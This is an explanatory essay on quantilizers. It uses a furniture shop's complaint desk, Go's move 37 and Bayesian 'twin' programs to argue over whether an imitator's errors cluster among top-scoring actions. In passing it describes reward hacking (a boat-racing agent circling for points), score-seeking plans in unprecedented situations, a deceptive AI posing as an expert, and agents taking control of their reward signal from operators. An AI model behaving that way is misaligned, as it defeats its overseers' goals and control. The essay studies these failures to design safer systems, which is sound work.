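# Why high-utility actions tend to lie where an imitator is least accurate

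## What it means for an imitator to be inaccurate where scores are high

A quantilizer is a design for an AI system that chooses at random among the better actions of a trusted distribution, instead of searching for the single action that scores highest. Jessica Taylor introduced it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. It addresses the problem that people can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a measurable stand-in, and whatever maximises the stand-in may be something nobody wanted. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a program that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners and got its best score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, without completing the race. A quantilizer stays close to what people ordinarily do, which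 in this game is to complete the race.

In practice the trusted distribution is usually a model that has learned to imitate people, and such models make errors. If the errors were spread evenly across the model's outputs, a quantilizer would make errors about as often as the model does. The claim is that they are concentrated among the actions with the highest scores, which are the ones a quantilizer picks.

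### A help desk and its imitator

A shop that sells furniture by post wants a program to answer complaints. A customer writes that a table arrived scratched. The shop's clerks have answered thousands of such letters. Some apologise and offer a replacement, some offer a partial refund, and a few ask for a photograph and promise nothing. The demonstrator distribution, p, is how often they would send each possible reply to this letter. The shop trains a language model, the imitator, on the old correspondence. The imitator has its own distribution, q, which resembles p to the extent that the training went well. The shop also has a formula that predicts from the text of a reply how satisfied the customer will be. This prediction is the proxy score, U. It leaves out much that the shop cares about, such as whether it can afford to keep the promises in the reply.

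The quantilizer samples from q, its base distribution, ranks the samples by U, and picks at random from the top fraction α. With α at 1%, the program could draft a thousand replies, keep the ten with the highest scores, and send one of them at random. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* recommends a model of human actions as the base distribution because nobody knows how to write a trustworthy one by hand.

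What makes the design attractive is a guarantee. Write s(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. Cutting away everything below the top fraction and rescaling the rest can multiply an action's probability by 1/α at most:

s(a) ≤ q(a) / α

If each action does some hidden harm, zero or more, that the score misses, then multiplying both sides by that harm and adding up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/α times that of its base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, puts the limit at 10 times for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% and 100 times for one that picks from the top 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the hidden harms are, but it covers only one choice at a time. When the harm comes from several choices in combination, two rounds at 1% can multiply it by 10,000 in the worst case, and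 MIRI counts repeated decisions among the design's weak points.

A factor of 100 is tolerable only if the expected harm under the base distribution is very small. *When to use quantilization* gives the usual reason for thinking it is: a teacher may forget to write some failures into the score but should not leave out the ones that the teacher often commits. This is reasonable to believe about the clerks, because if they regularly promised refunds that the shop does not pay, the shop would have noticed and put it in the formula. But the shop's experience is with p, the clerks' actual behavior, and the guarantee holds relative to q, the imitator's distribution, because the quantilizer samples from the imitator. Carey, whose quantilizers learned only from recorded samples of human play, lists the difference between p and q among the things that can invalidate the theory in practice.

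### Rare, inaccurate, overestimated

The density ratio measures the gap action by action. It is q(a)/p(a), the number of times more probable an action is under the imitator than under the people. Putting it into the guarantee, with c(a) for the hidden cost, gives a bound in terms of the clerks:

expected cost ≤ (1/α) × Σ p(a) × [q(a)/p(a)] × c(a)

The sum only needs to include actions that the quantilizer can pick. If the ratio never exceeds 3 among them, the shop still has a guarantee relative to its clerks, but it is three times weaker than before. If the imitator sometimes produces a reply that no clerk would send, p(a) is zero, so the ratio has no upper limit and there is no guarantee. Carey adopts a theorem from Taylor showing that if a strategy gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take, some hidden cost consistent with the demonstrations makes its performance arbitrarily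 bad.

The argument depends on overestimates among top-scoring actions. Being rare, being inaccurately predicted and being overestimated are different properties, though people often treat them as one. Suppose the clerks offer to send a carpenter to the customer's home once in 10,000 replies. If the imitator also gives that reply one chance in 10,000, the ratio is 1 and the imitator is accurate, however rare the reply is. If it gives one chance in 100,000, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the only result is that the program offers the carpenter less often than the clerks would. If it gives one chance in 1,000, it overestimates, and the bound for that reply weakens tenfold. Even then, clerks do sometimes give this reply, and the shop has some idea of what it costs.

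No clerk would send a reply promising the customer free furniture for life, but the imitator has learned from many generous letters and gives it one chance in 10,000. That is the same probability it gives the carpenter reply, which it models accurately, so distinguishing the two requires knowledge of the clerks as well as q. An imitator mistake is an action like this promise, which the imitator sometimes produces but the demonstrators would practically never take. A mistake need not be harmful, since an explanation clearer than any clerk has written would also count as one. But the clerks' record doesn't show whether a given mistake is harmful.

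Ordinary measures of accuracy can miss such cases. If clerks send a reply 30% of the time and an imitator gives it 33%, the imitator is off by three percentage points. That is 300 times the error on the lifetime promise, but the ratio of the two probabilities is only 1.1, which is harmless. An imitator's errors also can't all be underestimates. Both distributions add up to one, so an imitator that gives some replies too little probability must give others too much, and it is an open question which ones.

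Errors in the score are a different and better-studied problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse a close relative of quantilization that draws N samples from a model and keeps the best. They prove that with an imperfect score this method gets worse once N is large enough, and they trace the decline to the score's errors in the tail of the model's distribution. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, deliberately added errors to a simulator that scored a robot's candidate movements, but did not change the model that proposed them. On a task of handing over a soda, the robot succeeded in half its attempts with 5 candidates to choose from and in a tenth with 75. The furniture shop's score could work well on the clerks' letters and still fail on the imitator's, because the imitator writes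 kinds of letters that the score never had to rank. The two problems are connected, because a harmful mistake by the imitator gets through only if the score fails to mark it down.

### How many mistakes survive selection

A number borrowed from drug discovery shows how much selection changes the share of mistakes. Chemists rank a library of molecules by a computed score, test the top of the list, and want to know how much richer the top is in molecules that work. *DOCKSTRING* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, defines the enrichment factor as the rate of working molecules in the selected subset over their rate in the whole library. With imitator mistakes in place of working molecules, it is

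enrichment factor = P(mistake | selected) / P(mistake)

where both probabilities refer to the imitator's samples. By Bayes' theorem, P(mistake | selected) equals P(selected | mistake) × P(mistake) / P(selected). The share of mistakes cancels, and P(selected) is α by definition, so

enrichment factor = P(selected | mistake) / α

In words, it is the chance that a mistake lands in the top fraction, divided by the size of that fraction. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (2024) derives the same identity for molecules and bases a measurement method on it. In the shop, one can collect a batch of known mistakes and a batch of ordinary drafts, score both, and compare the fractions that clear the cutoff. This doesn't require knowing how common mistakes are overall. But the known mistakes have to be a fair sample of those the imitator makes, and people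 tend to collect the memorable ones.

Suppose the imitator writes 100,000 drafts, 0.1% of them (100 drafts) are mistakes, and α is 1%, so 1,000 drafts are selected. The positions of the 100 mistakes in the ranking then determine what the customer gets.

| Mistakes that land in the top 1% | Enrichment factor | Mistakes as a share of selected replies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0% |
| 1 of 100 (scores independent of mistakes) | 1 | 0.1% |
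| 10 of 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 5% |
| all 100 | 100 | 10% |

If mistakes are unrelated to the score, they make up 0.1% of replies both before and after selection. If every mistake scores at the very top, one selected reply in ten is a mistake. With average damage of 500 dollars per mistake, the expected damage per reply then rises from 50 cents to 50 dollars. This hundredfold rise matches the cost bound, because if each mistake has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the ratio of expected costs is the enrichment factor. Taylor's guarantee allows for this case, shown in the bottom row, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a real imitator comes anywhere near it.

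Stricter selection raises the worst-case share of mistakes. When α is 0.1%, only 100 drafts survive, and in the worst case all of them are mistakes, while under independence the share is still 0.1%. The factor cannot exceed 1,000 in this example however small α gets, because a selection made up entirely of mistakes is 1,000 times as rich in them as the original samples. *DOCKSTRING* has the same ceiling because it counts the best-scoring 0.1% of its library as working.

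The factor can also fall below 1, because some of an imitator's mistakes score low. Examples are a reply that breaks off mid-sentence or one that answers somebody else's letter. No clerk would send those, but customers would hate them, so selection discards them. Khattar and colleagues found a similar effect in the robot experiments when the score came from an accurate simulator. Going from one candidate to 75 cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. A violation is not quite an imitator mistake, and their score explicitly penalised violations, so the result carries over to the help desk only to the extent that U penalises what the imitator gets wrong.

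### The argument and the two positions

The argument that mistakes crowd into the top has three steps.

1. Actions with top scores are rare in human data.
2. Imitators are inaccurate about what is rare.
3. The errors that matter there are overestimates of things people would not do.

The first step sounds true by definition, since a quantilizer at 1% draws from just 1% of its base distribution. It isn't. If the best-scoring reply to the scratched table is also the commonest, say a plain apology with a replacement, then the top 1% is a slice of one very common reply, and the imitator has thousands of examples of it. (This protects the shop only if few mistakes score higher still. Where the lifetime promise beats the apology, it goes to the front of the queue regardless.)

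The second step concerns coverage, the amount of training data in the region that selection will draw from. If the clerks left 10,000 letters and only the best 1% resemble what the quantilizer will pick, the imitator has about 100 relevant examples. Whether 100 is few depends on how much those letters have in common with the rest. The third step is separate because sparse data can just as well lead to underestimates. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical study of what a language model gains from learning to predict text, argues that a model will hardly cover the good answers to a task unless its training data does. A model that fails in this way produces good answers too rarely, which makes a quantilizer less useful but does not by itself make it dangerous.

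On the structural view, high scores and an imitator's mistakes are linked because of how selection and learning work in general. Selecting on any worthwhile score favours actions at the edge of what people do. Any learner has the least evidence there, and it must leave some probability on actions it cannot rule out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) formalises this reasoning for unprecedented situations. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues informally that harder selection reaches outputs that are less likely under the model, and that these are more likely to include something no human would have produced, such as the plan of a deceptive AI playing the part of a human expert.

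On the contingent view, the link depends on the task, the data and the imitator. Some scores are highest for what practised people do most reliably, some mistakes score badly, and the enrichment factor may be 30 at one help desk and 0.3 at the next. A reader commenting under the same post leans this way. The reader thinks the purely statistical trade-off between filtering and safety is probably unimportant, and worries more about training data that was unsafe to begin with. Unsafe behaviour in that data is part of p itself, so a perfect imitator would reproduce it in full.

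The structural view is easier to refute. It implies an enrichment factor above 1 on nearly any task once α is small enough, so a few tasks with a useful score and hard selection where the factor stays at or below 1 would be strong evidence against it. The contingent view predicts that the factor varies between tasks, which almost any set of results would show. It becomes a serious alternative only if its proponents can say in advance which features of a task raise or lower the factor.

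## The structural view: why top-scoring actions are rare in human data

The furniture shop's clerks want satisfied customers, so if one kind of reply satisfied customers far better than the rest, we would expect them to send it all the time. When a reply scores very high but the clerks hardly ever send it, there must be a reason, and that reason matters more for safety than the rarity itself.

The reply may have a cost the score omits. A clerk could refund the full price, let the customer keep the table and add a free chair. Customers would love this, but clerks avoid it because the shop would lose money on every letter. The score doesn't measure money, so the clerks' avoidance is the only trace of that cost in the data.

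A top-scoring reply may also be rare because nobody has thought of it. For example, a shop could answer a complaint about a scratch by sending a stick of matching wax with a note on how to rub it in. This might please most customers and cost the shop two dollars.

High-scoring actions may also be rare because people lack the ability to take them. A customer in Finland would be delighted by a letter in perfect Finnish, but none of the clerks speaks Finnish. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes how, with enough samples, a model of human experts can imitate a biologist more capable than any likely to be alive, or a living biologist having the best insight of a lifetime.

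Rarity is a warning sign only when a drawback missing from the score explains it. The wax and the Finnish letter are as rare as the ruinous refund, but the shop would be glad to have both. None of the three replies appears in the old correspondence, so it can't be used to tell the good ones from the bad one. Even a drawback missing from the score can be harmless to the shop. For example, clerks avoid long letters because they are tedious to write, which is no reason for a program to avoid them.

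Drawbacks that the score omits may explain more of the rarity at the top of the ranking than further down. Clerks try things, see how customers react and copy each other, so a reply that is easy to think of, easy to write and free of hidden drawbacks would spread through the office and stop being rare. A hidden drawback is one of the few things that would keep a high-scoring reply rare for years. This argument is persuasive for clerks who have answered thousands of complaints and heard back from the customers, but much less so for people who are new to a task or never find out how their choices turned out.

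### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

Taylor has given a more general argument, which starts from Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Write V(a) for what a reply is really worth to the shop, in dollars, and let the score U(a) be an estimate of it. Suppose that the score's average error over the base distribution is at most k:

Σ q(a) × |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k

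Each reply adds its error times its probability to the average error, so the error on any one reply can reach k/q(a) but not exceed it. If k is one dollar, the score for an apology that makes up 30% of replies can be off by at most $3.33. The score for a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be off by $10,000 without raising the average error above a dollar. A shop that tests its formula on a few hundred ordinary letters would probably miss an error like this.

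The same inequality also limits how common large overestimates can be. All the replies that the score overrates by $500 or more must have a combined probability of at most 1 in 500, since otherwise they alone would push the average error above a dollar. So a reply that is at the top only because the score greatly overrates it must be rare. This is probably the best general support for the first step, because it needs no assumption about clerks, furniture or learning.

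The argument is still only about what can happen. A score with an average error of one dollar may be off by about a dollar everywhere, in which case the top of the ranking contains no large overestimates. The argument also doesn't establish whether replies that deserve their high scores are common or rare.

Taylor goes on to ask how a cautious agent should choose if it knows the average error and nothing else. In the worst case, all of the error sits on whichever actions the agent favours most relative to the base distribution. An agent that picks some reply 50 times as often as the base distribution does could lose 50 times k. The best defence is to set a limit on how much to favour any action, and to use the whole of that limit on the actions with the highest scores. This is exactly what a quantilizer does. Its choices are worth at least

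average U of the selected actions − k/α

and if this comes out negative, the cautious agent does nothing. Suppose the top 10% of drafts have an average score of $40, the top 1% have an average score of $60, and k is one dollar. Selecting the top 10% guarantees the shop 40 − 10 = $30. Selecting the top 1% guarantees 60 − 100 = −$40, so the better-looking drafts are the worse bet.

Even this guarantee is shaky with an imitator, because the shop will have measured k as an average over the clerks' letters. Those letters don't promise free furniture for life, so a letter that does adds nothing to the average, however wrong its score is.

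### Wanting more than people usually achieve

Taylor's argument explains why rare actions are risky to select. Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a powerful agent can't do without them. A system that draws one sample from a model of good people is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Keeping the best of many samples makes both outcomes more likely.

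The post adds that the gain in power is small for the computation it takes. Keeping the best 1% takes about 100 samples for each action and is equivalent to halving the set of candidates about 6.6 times (log₂ 100). Keeping the best 0.01% takes 10,000 samples, 100 times as many, but only doubles the number of halvings to about 13. Jermyn thinks the computing power would probably be better used to train bigger models for longer.

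In a 2023 question listed on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors AI safety forums, Alex Altair asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution, which might avoid the trade-off. If the disasters are at the 99.99th percentile and the 99th is good enough, the agent could take actions around the 99th and exclude those above. One forum reply grants that this works for a task like stacking blocks. It would not work for curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI, because people don't ordinarily do anything that achieves those results, and restricting the system to likely actions would rule them out.

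According to the reply, a plan can also be extreme even if each choice in it is moderate. A plan of 100 decisions, each at the 99th percentile of human choices, is far rarer than a 99th-percentile plan. If the decisions were independent, a person would have a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of making 100 top-1% choices in a row.

This argument is hard to dispute for results that nobody has ever achieved, but most uses of AI don't require such results. The shop would be happy with replies as good as those its best clerk writes on a good day. A program can also outdo people by making their ordinary good choices more reliably, as some imitators of chess players do. How far the argument applies to the help desk therefore depends on how many of the top-scoring replies are of common kinds and how many are of uncommon kinds.

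### How a small minority can fill the top ranks

Suppose that 99% of the drafts are of usual kinds, and their scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining 1% are of unusual kinds, and their scores have mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2. The example doesn't depend on imitator mistakes, because clerks write unusual drafts too and the imitator could reproduce their frequency perfectly. Out of 100,000 drafts, 1,000 are unusual, and about 60% of those score below the average usual draft.

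The table gives the share of unusual drafts among those selected, for three assumptions about how widely their scores spread.

| Standard deviation of unusual drafts | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as usual drafts) | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0.12% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| 2 | 8% | 32% | 89% |

If unusual drafts have a standard deviation of 2, their share rises from one in a hundred to about nine in ten under the hardest selection. Their average is just as poor as before, but the wider spread puts some of them very high, where very few usual drafts score. A score of 4 is four standard deviations above the mean for usual drafts, and about three in 100,000 of them reach it. For unusual drafts it is only 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 80 reaches it.

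If the scores of unusual and conventional drafts have the same spread, the result reverses. Unusual drafts make up 0.17% of the top 0.1%, about a sixth of their share in the whole batch, and stricter selection lowers their share further. Selecting on the score would then make the program more conventional than the clerks.

One can work out where the balance tips. Let z be the number of standard deviations a usual draft must be above the mean to make the cut, and d the amount by which unusual drafts are worse on average. Both kinds then have the same chance of selection when the standard deviation of the unusual drafts is

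1 + d/z

With d = 0.5, the tipping point is 1.21 for the top 1% (z = 2.33) and 1.13 for the top 0.01% (z = 3.72), so stricter selection requires less extra spread. With bell curves, any extra spread, however slight, is sufficient once α is small enough, as the structural view implies.

Real scores need not follow bell curves, though. A customer can't be more than completely satisfied, so if a plain apology with a replacement already scores close to the maximum, an unusual reply has little room to score higher. Unusual replies might also vary more only because so many of them are terrible, in which case they would have a large standard deviation but still hardly ever reach the top. So the first step depends on whether unusual human actions really have the longer upper tail, and researchers have collected data that bear on this for some kinds of work.

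### Novelty in invention and science

Inventors come closest to the pattern in the table's last row. *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (Fleming, 2001) finds that experiments with new components and new combinations produce inventions that are less useful on average but more variable, with more failures and more breakthroughs. The example assumes the same lower mean and wider spread on both sides.

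*Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention* (Arts and Veugelers, 2015) reports a different result, based on 26 years of American biotechnology patents. Inventions that combined familiar components for the first time were more useful on average, more likely to be breakthroughs and less likely to fail. The two results may be compatible, since Fleming's inventors were also working with components they didn't know well. Both show that new combinations are over-represented among the best inventions, which is all that the first step needs. But in the biotechnology patents, the fact that nobody had tried a combination before was no sign that it was a bad idea.

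Scientific papers allow a similar test, with citations as the score. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) count a paper as novel if it cites journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they give more weight to combinations that were harder to make. They describe novel research as having a high potential for major impact but also being less certain to have any. They find that citations to novel papers vary more, which again supports the assumption of a wider spread.

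The largest of these studies, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi 2013), examined 17.9 million papers and found a more complicated pattern. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, Uzzi's team compared how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. A paper counts as highly conventional if its median pair is more common than that of most papers, and as novel if at least a tenth of its pairs are rarer than chance would predict. A "hit" is a paper in the top 5% by citations over eight years. Dividing a group's hit rate by the overall rate of 5% gives the group's over-representation among hits. This is the enrichment factor, calculated for a kind of paper instead of for imitator mistakes.

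| Mix of references | Hits per 100 papers | Over-representation among hits |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with some novel pairs | 9.11 | 1.8 |
| Conventional, without novel pairs | 5.82 | 1.2 |
| Unconventional, with novel pairs | 5.33 | 1.1 |
| Unconventional, without novel pairs | 2.05 | 0.4 |

Papers that are unusual throughout do slightly worse than thoroughly conventional ones. The most successful group draws mainly on very familiar combinations and adds a few unusual ones. These papers are 1.8 times as common among hits as among all papers, but because only 6.7% of papers have this mix, they make up only about 12% of hits. By comparison, in the spread example with a standard deviation of 2, unusual actions would be 2.8 times as common in the top 5% as they are overall.

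This supports only a mild version of the first step. Top papers contain rare ingredients more often than other papers, but most of their content is ordinary. If the best replies to a scratched table are similar (the usual apology, the usual replacement and one new idea), an imitator has seen thousands of examples of nearly every sentence, though it may still be inaccurate about the new one. The comparison is also limited because papers are cited partly for being close to what other scientists are already working on, so citations are likely to favour conventional work more than a measure of scientific value would. Another limit is that the top 5% is a mild selection compared with the cutoffs at which the example shows a large effect.

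### Professional Go players and move 37

The board game Go has a score very close to what its players want, which science lacks. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. They called a move novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence of moves that no earlier game in the database contained.

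Before superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017, novel moves were worse than other moves by 0.61 percentage points of winning chance, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. This fits the lower mean in the spread example, but it is a comparison of averages, so it doesn't show whether the quality of novel moves also varied more. A novel sequence also need not contain a strange move, because openings branch so quickly that 99% of them are new by move 21, whatever the players do.

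Another of their figures is harder to reconcile with the structural view. About 40% of the human moves were the move KataGo judged best, so professionals gave the top-scoring action an average probability of about 0.4. A quantilizer that used an accurate imitator of these players and scored moves with KataGo's evaluation would often have nothing rare to select, as with the plain apology at the help desk. Some of the 40% must come from recent players who had studied with the programs, but the best action in this game is still often a very common one.

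The famous exception is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, won the match by four games to one in March 2016, and move 37 astonished commentators and helped it win the second game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's history of the program, puts the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000. This estimate came from a network that the developers had first trained on thousands of expert games to predict what a human would play. It is a value of q, the imitator's probability, and nobody can check it against p by counting, because players almost never reach the same position twice that late in a game. AlphaGo chose the move by looking ahead, after playing thousands of games against versions of itself, rather than by sampling from its imitator.

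A quantilizer would rarely have played move 37. If it was the best move and had a probability of 1 in 10,000, selecting from the top 1% would raise its chance to 1 in 100 at most. Only selecting from the top 0.01% would make the move certain, and the quantilizer would then also be certain to play any equally improbable blunder that received the highest score.

People had not been playing moves like this, even though the move helped win the game and had no hidden drawback, since only winning counts. In its account of the match, Google credits AlphaGo with finding solutions that people would not consider or have been trained not to play. Players may avoid a move because their teachers did, even if no one has tested in a long time whether it is bad. People could also make such moves, as Lee did when he won the fourth game with move 78, which had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

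Professionals' later play also suggests that they had been overlooking good moves. Shin and colleagues report that players began to leave known sequences earlier once they could study superhuman play, and that the gap in quality between novel and other moves shrank from 0.61 points to about 0.09. Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement, because players also improved on moves that differed from the program's choice and on moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations.

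As far as anyone can tell, a rare move with a high score in Go is usually a good move, because the score leaves out almost nothing the players care about. But the help desk's score leaves out whether the shop can afford its promises. A reply that clerks send once in 10,000 letters could be the stick of wax or the ruinous refund, and neither its frequency nor its score is enough to tell which.

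## The structural view: unprecedented situations and simple high-scoring plans

Suppose the furniture shop begins selling garden sheds, and a customer writes that the wind has blown one into a neighbour's pond. No clerk has ever answered a letter about a shed, so the old correspondence doesn't determine what a clerk would write. Cohen and colleagues argue that in such a situation a careful learner must assign some probability to almost any behaviour that is simple to describe, including "write whatever scores highest". If they are right, the link between an imitator's errors and high scores comes from learning itself, and holds for any task and any amount of data.

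The paper, by Cohen and colleagues at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, is about agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Chatbot developers usually penalise such an agent for straying from an imitator of human text, and the distance between the two is usually measured by the KL divergence.

### Close to the imitator, far from people

If s(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, its divergence from the imitator is

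KL(s‖q) = Σ s(a) × ln[s(a)/q(a)]

Each action the agent chooses is some number of times more probable under the agent than under the imitator. The divergence is the average logarithm of that number over the agent's choices. Natural logarithms give it in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one bit equal to 0.69 nats. If the agent always sends a reply that the imitator sends once in 100 letters, the divergence is 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits.

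A limit on KL divergence is a sensible precaution, because the divergence is infinite if the agent ever does something that is impossible under the imitator. Limiting the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the agent and the imitator in the probability of any event, is much worse. A limit of 1% would let the agent do something the imitator would never do 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more probable than under the imitator are those that maximise the score, even if the imitator is perfect.

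A small KL divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the people it imitates. Suppose the imitator matches the clerks except that it promises free furniture for life once in 10,000 replies, which the clerks never do. Training reduces KL(p‖q), where p is the clerks' distribution and q is the imitator's. This divergence averages over what the clerks do, so it is only 0.0001 nats here. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the clerks.

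So far, this shows only that such mistakes are possible. The main theorem is meant to show that an ideal learner must make them, and that they include high-scoring plans.

### The program that waits

The ideal learner in the theorem uses Bayesian mixture prediction. It keeps a weighted list of hypotheses about the clerks, each a program that gives a probability to every possible next reply, and it predicts with the weighted average. After every real letter, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program had given to what the clerk wrote, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Take two equally weighted programs, one of which gives a replacement offer a 60% chance and the other 20%. The learner's prediction is 40%. If the clerk does offer a replacement, the weights become three to one and the next prediction is 50%.

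The starting weights favour simple explanations. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and 20 extra bits divide it by about a million. If the list includes every possible program, the method is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of something is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises it.

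Now take any program that predicts the clerks well, and write a twin for it. The twin behaves identically until some event E happens, for example the first letter about a shed. From then on it searches for the replies that achieve a high total score U, and predicts that the clerk will send those. The twin is longer than the original by at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(target) + d bits

where the target tells the search when a plan is good enough to stop, and d is a fixed overhead for the search procedure and a few if-statements.

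Before the first shed letter, the program and its twin give exactly the same probability to every letter in the archive. No past letter can therefore favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays at 2^−Δ or above, whether the archive holds ten letters or ten billion. Every program on the list has a twin like this, so together the twins hold more than 2^−Δ of the total weight. When the shed letter arrives, the imitator's prediction must satisfy

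q(plan) ≥ 2^−Δ × (probability of the plan under the score-seeking search)

If Δ is 20 bits and the search settles on one plan, the imitator gives that plan at least about a one-in-a-million chance, even if the clerks would never follow it. The imitator must also give some probability to twins that switch to Latin or repeat one word forever, but choosing by score selects for the score-seeking twins.

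Some near-optimal policy therefore has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. The October 2024 version of the paper prints the bound as the sum of the four lengths divided by log 2. If the logarithm is base 2, the divisor is 1 and the bound is Δ bits, as in the proof. If the logarithm is natural, the bound is 1.44Δ nats, which still holds but is about twice the bound derived in the proof.

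Twenty bits is a convenient figure but probably a very optimistic one for the argument. Ordinary program text uses eight bits per character, so 20 bits can't hold even three characters. An instruction of 40 characters takes 320 bits and would have a weight of about 1 in 10⁹⁶. A denser language would shorten this, but the overhead still has to cover a whole search procedure, and Cohen and colleagues call it small without putting a number on it. Specifying the target can add more bits. They note that the target can often be a simple number, though the plan may then fall further short of the best possible score.

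Even a large Δ may fit within a KL budget that covers an agent's whole lifetime. The divergence over a lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so an agent can imitate people and use none of the budget until something unprecedented happens, then use all of it to switch to another plan. The theorem doesn't establish that the new plan is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a very capable agent can get near-maximal reward permanently only by unsafe means, such as taking control of the reward signal from its operators.

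### Why more data hardly helps

A longer archive does cover more kinds of event. Once clerks have answered a few letters about sheds, the twins that diverge on sheds have made bad predictions and lost their weight. As the archive grows, the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex, so its K(E) is larger. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly, more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

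The proof uses a simple event, the arrival of a particular moment. If the shop's letters are numbered in order, letter 2²⁰ comes a little after the millionth and letter 2³⁰ a little after the billionth. A program can specify either one by its exponent alone, and changing the exponent from 20 to 30 lengthens the description by about one bit. So a thousand times more correspondence only roughly halves the guaranteed weight of the twins that wait for the next power of two.

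However, the proposition puts no limit on how far away the event may be. After letter 2²⁰, the next power of two is another million letters off. A follow-up paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), also limits how many moments can be very simple to single out. It measures the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts exactly then. It also uses a related quantity, the probability that a program made of random bits halts at that moment. These probabilities add up to less than one along any history, so fewer than 1,024 moments in an endless history can have a probability of 1 in 1,024 or more. Although simple surprises never run out, a help desk that answers thousands of letters a day would therefore meet most of its letters at moments that are hard to single out with a short program.

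Ebtekar and Cohen use the same uncertainty as a safeguard. Their agent expects high rewards but can't rule out that a new kind of event will bring a very large penalty, so it hands control to a trusted mentor when a situation is sufficiently novel. They acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it gives up some harmless actions too. For example, it would forgo the stick of wax as well as the ruinous refund.

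### What the bound means for a quantilizer

Selection makes each action in the top fraction 1/α times as probable as it was under the imitator, except one that the cutoff divides. Unless that one makes up much of the selection, the average of the logarithms is simply

KL = ln(1/α)

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an α of 1 in 22,026, and 20 nats to 1 in 485 million. The table shows this for a plan that has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰ under the imitator and scores higher than anything else.

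| Selected fraction α | KL from the imitator | Chance that the quantilizer picks the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10,500 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 nats | 1 in 105 |
| 1 in 22,026 | 10 nats | 1 in 48 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 95% |
| 1 in 485 million | 13.9 nats | certain |

In the last row the plan fills the whole selection by itself, so the divergence is ln 2²⁰, or 13.9 nats, instead of 20. At 1% the plan is still very unlikely, and would be a worry only if the damage were enormous. If the plan takes 40 bits instead of 20, its chance falls by another factor of a million in the first four rows. Reaching the lower rows takes a great deal of sampling. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping the best of n samples gives a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. A shop using this method would need about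 60,000 drafts per letter to reach 10 nats.

A quantilizer is also safer than an arbitrary agent with the same divergence. The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures that has KL in the middle and, at one end, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions. Penalising that largest ratio produces a quantilizer. Because KL is an average, an agent limited to 10 nats could take an action half the time that the imitator takes once in 1.9 billion tries. A quantilizer with the same limit would take that action at most once in 88,000 tries.

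If a help desk program selects one reply at a time, then once it has sent a reply that no clerk would send, the imitator's weights shift strongly towards the twins, and the rest of the twins' plan becomes quite probable. Most of the improbability is in the first step, and a quantilizer can multiply the probability of that step by at most 1/α. However, a plan that begins with replies clerks might also send could spread the improbability over several replies. The theorem is therefore most worrying for a quantilizer that ranks whole long plans and selects very hard among them, as someone might do to get results beyond human ability.

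### A teacher who stops talking

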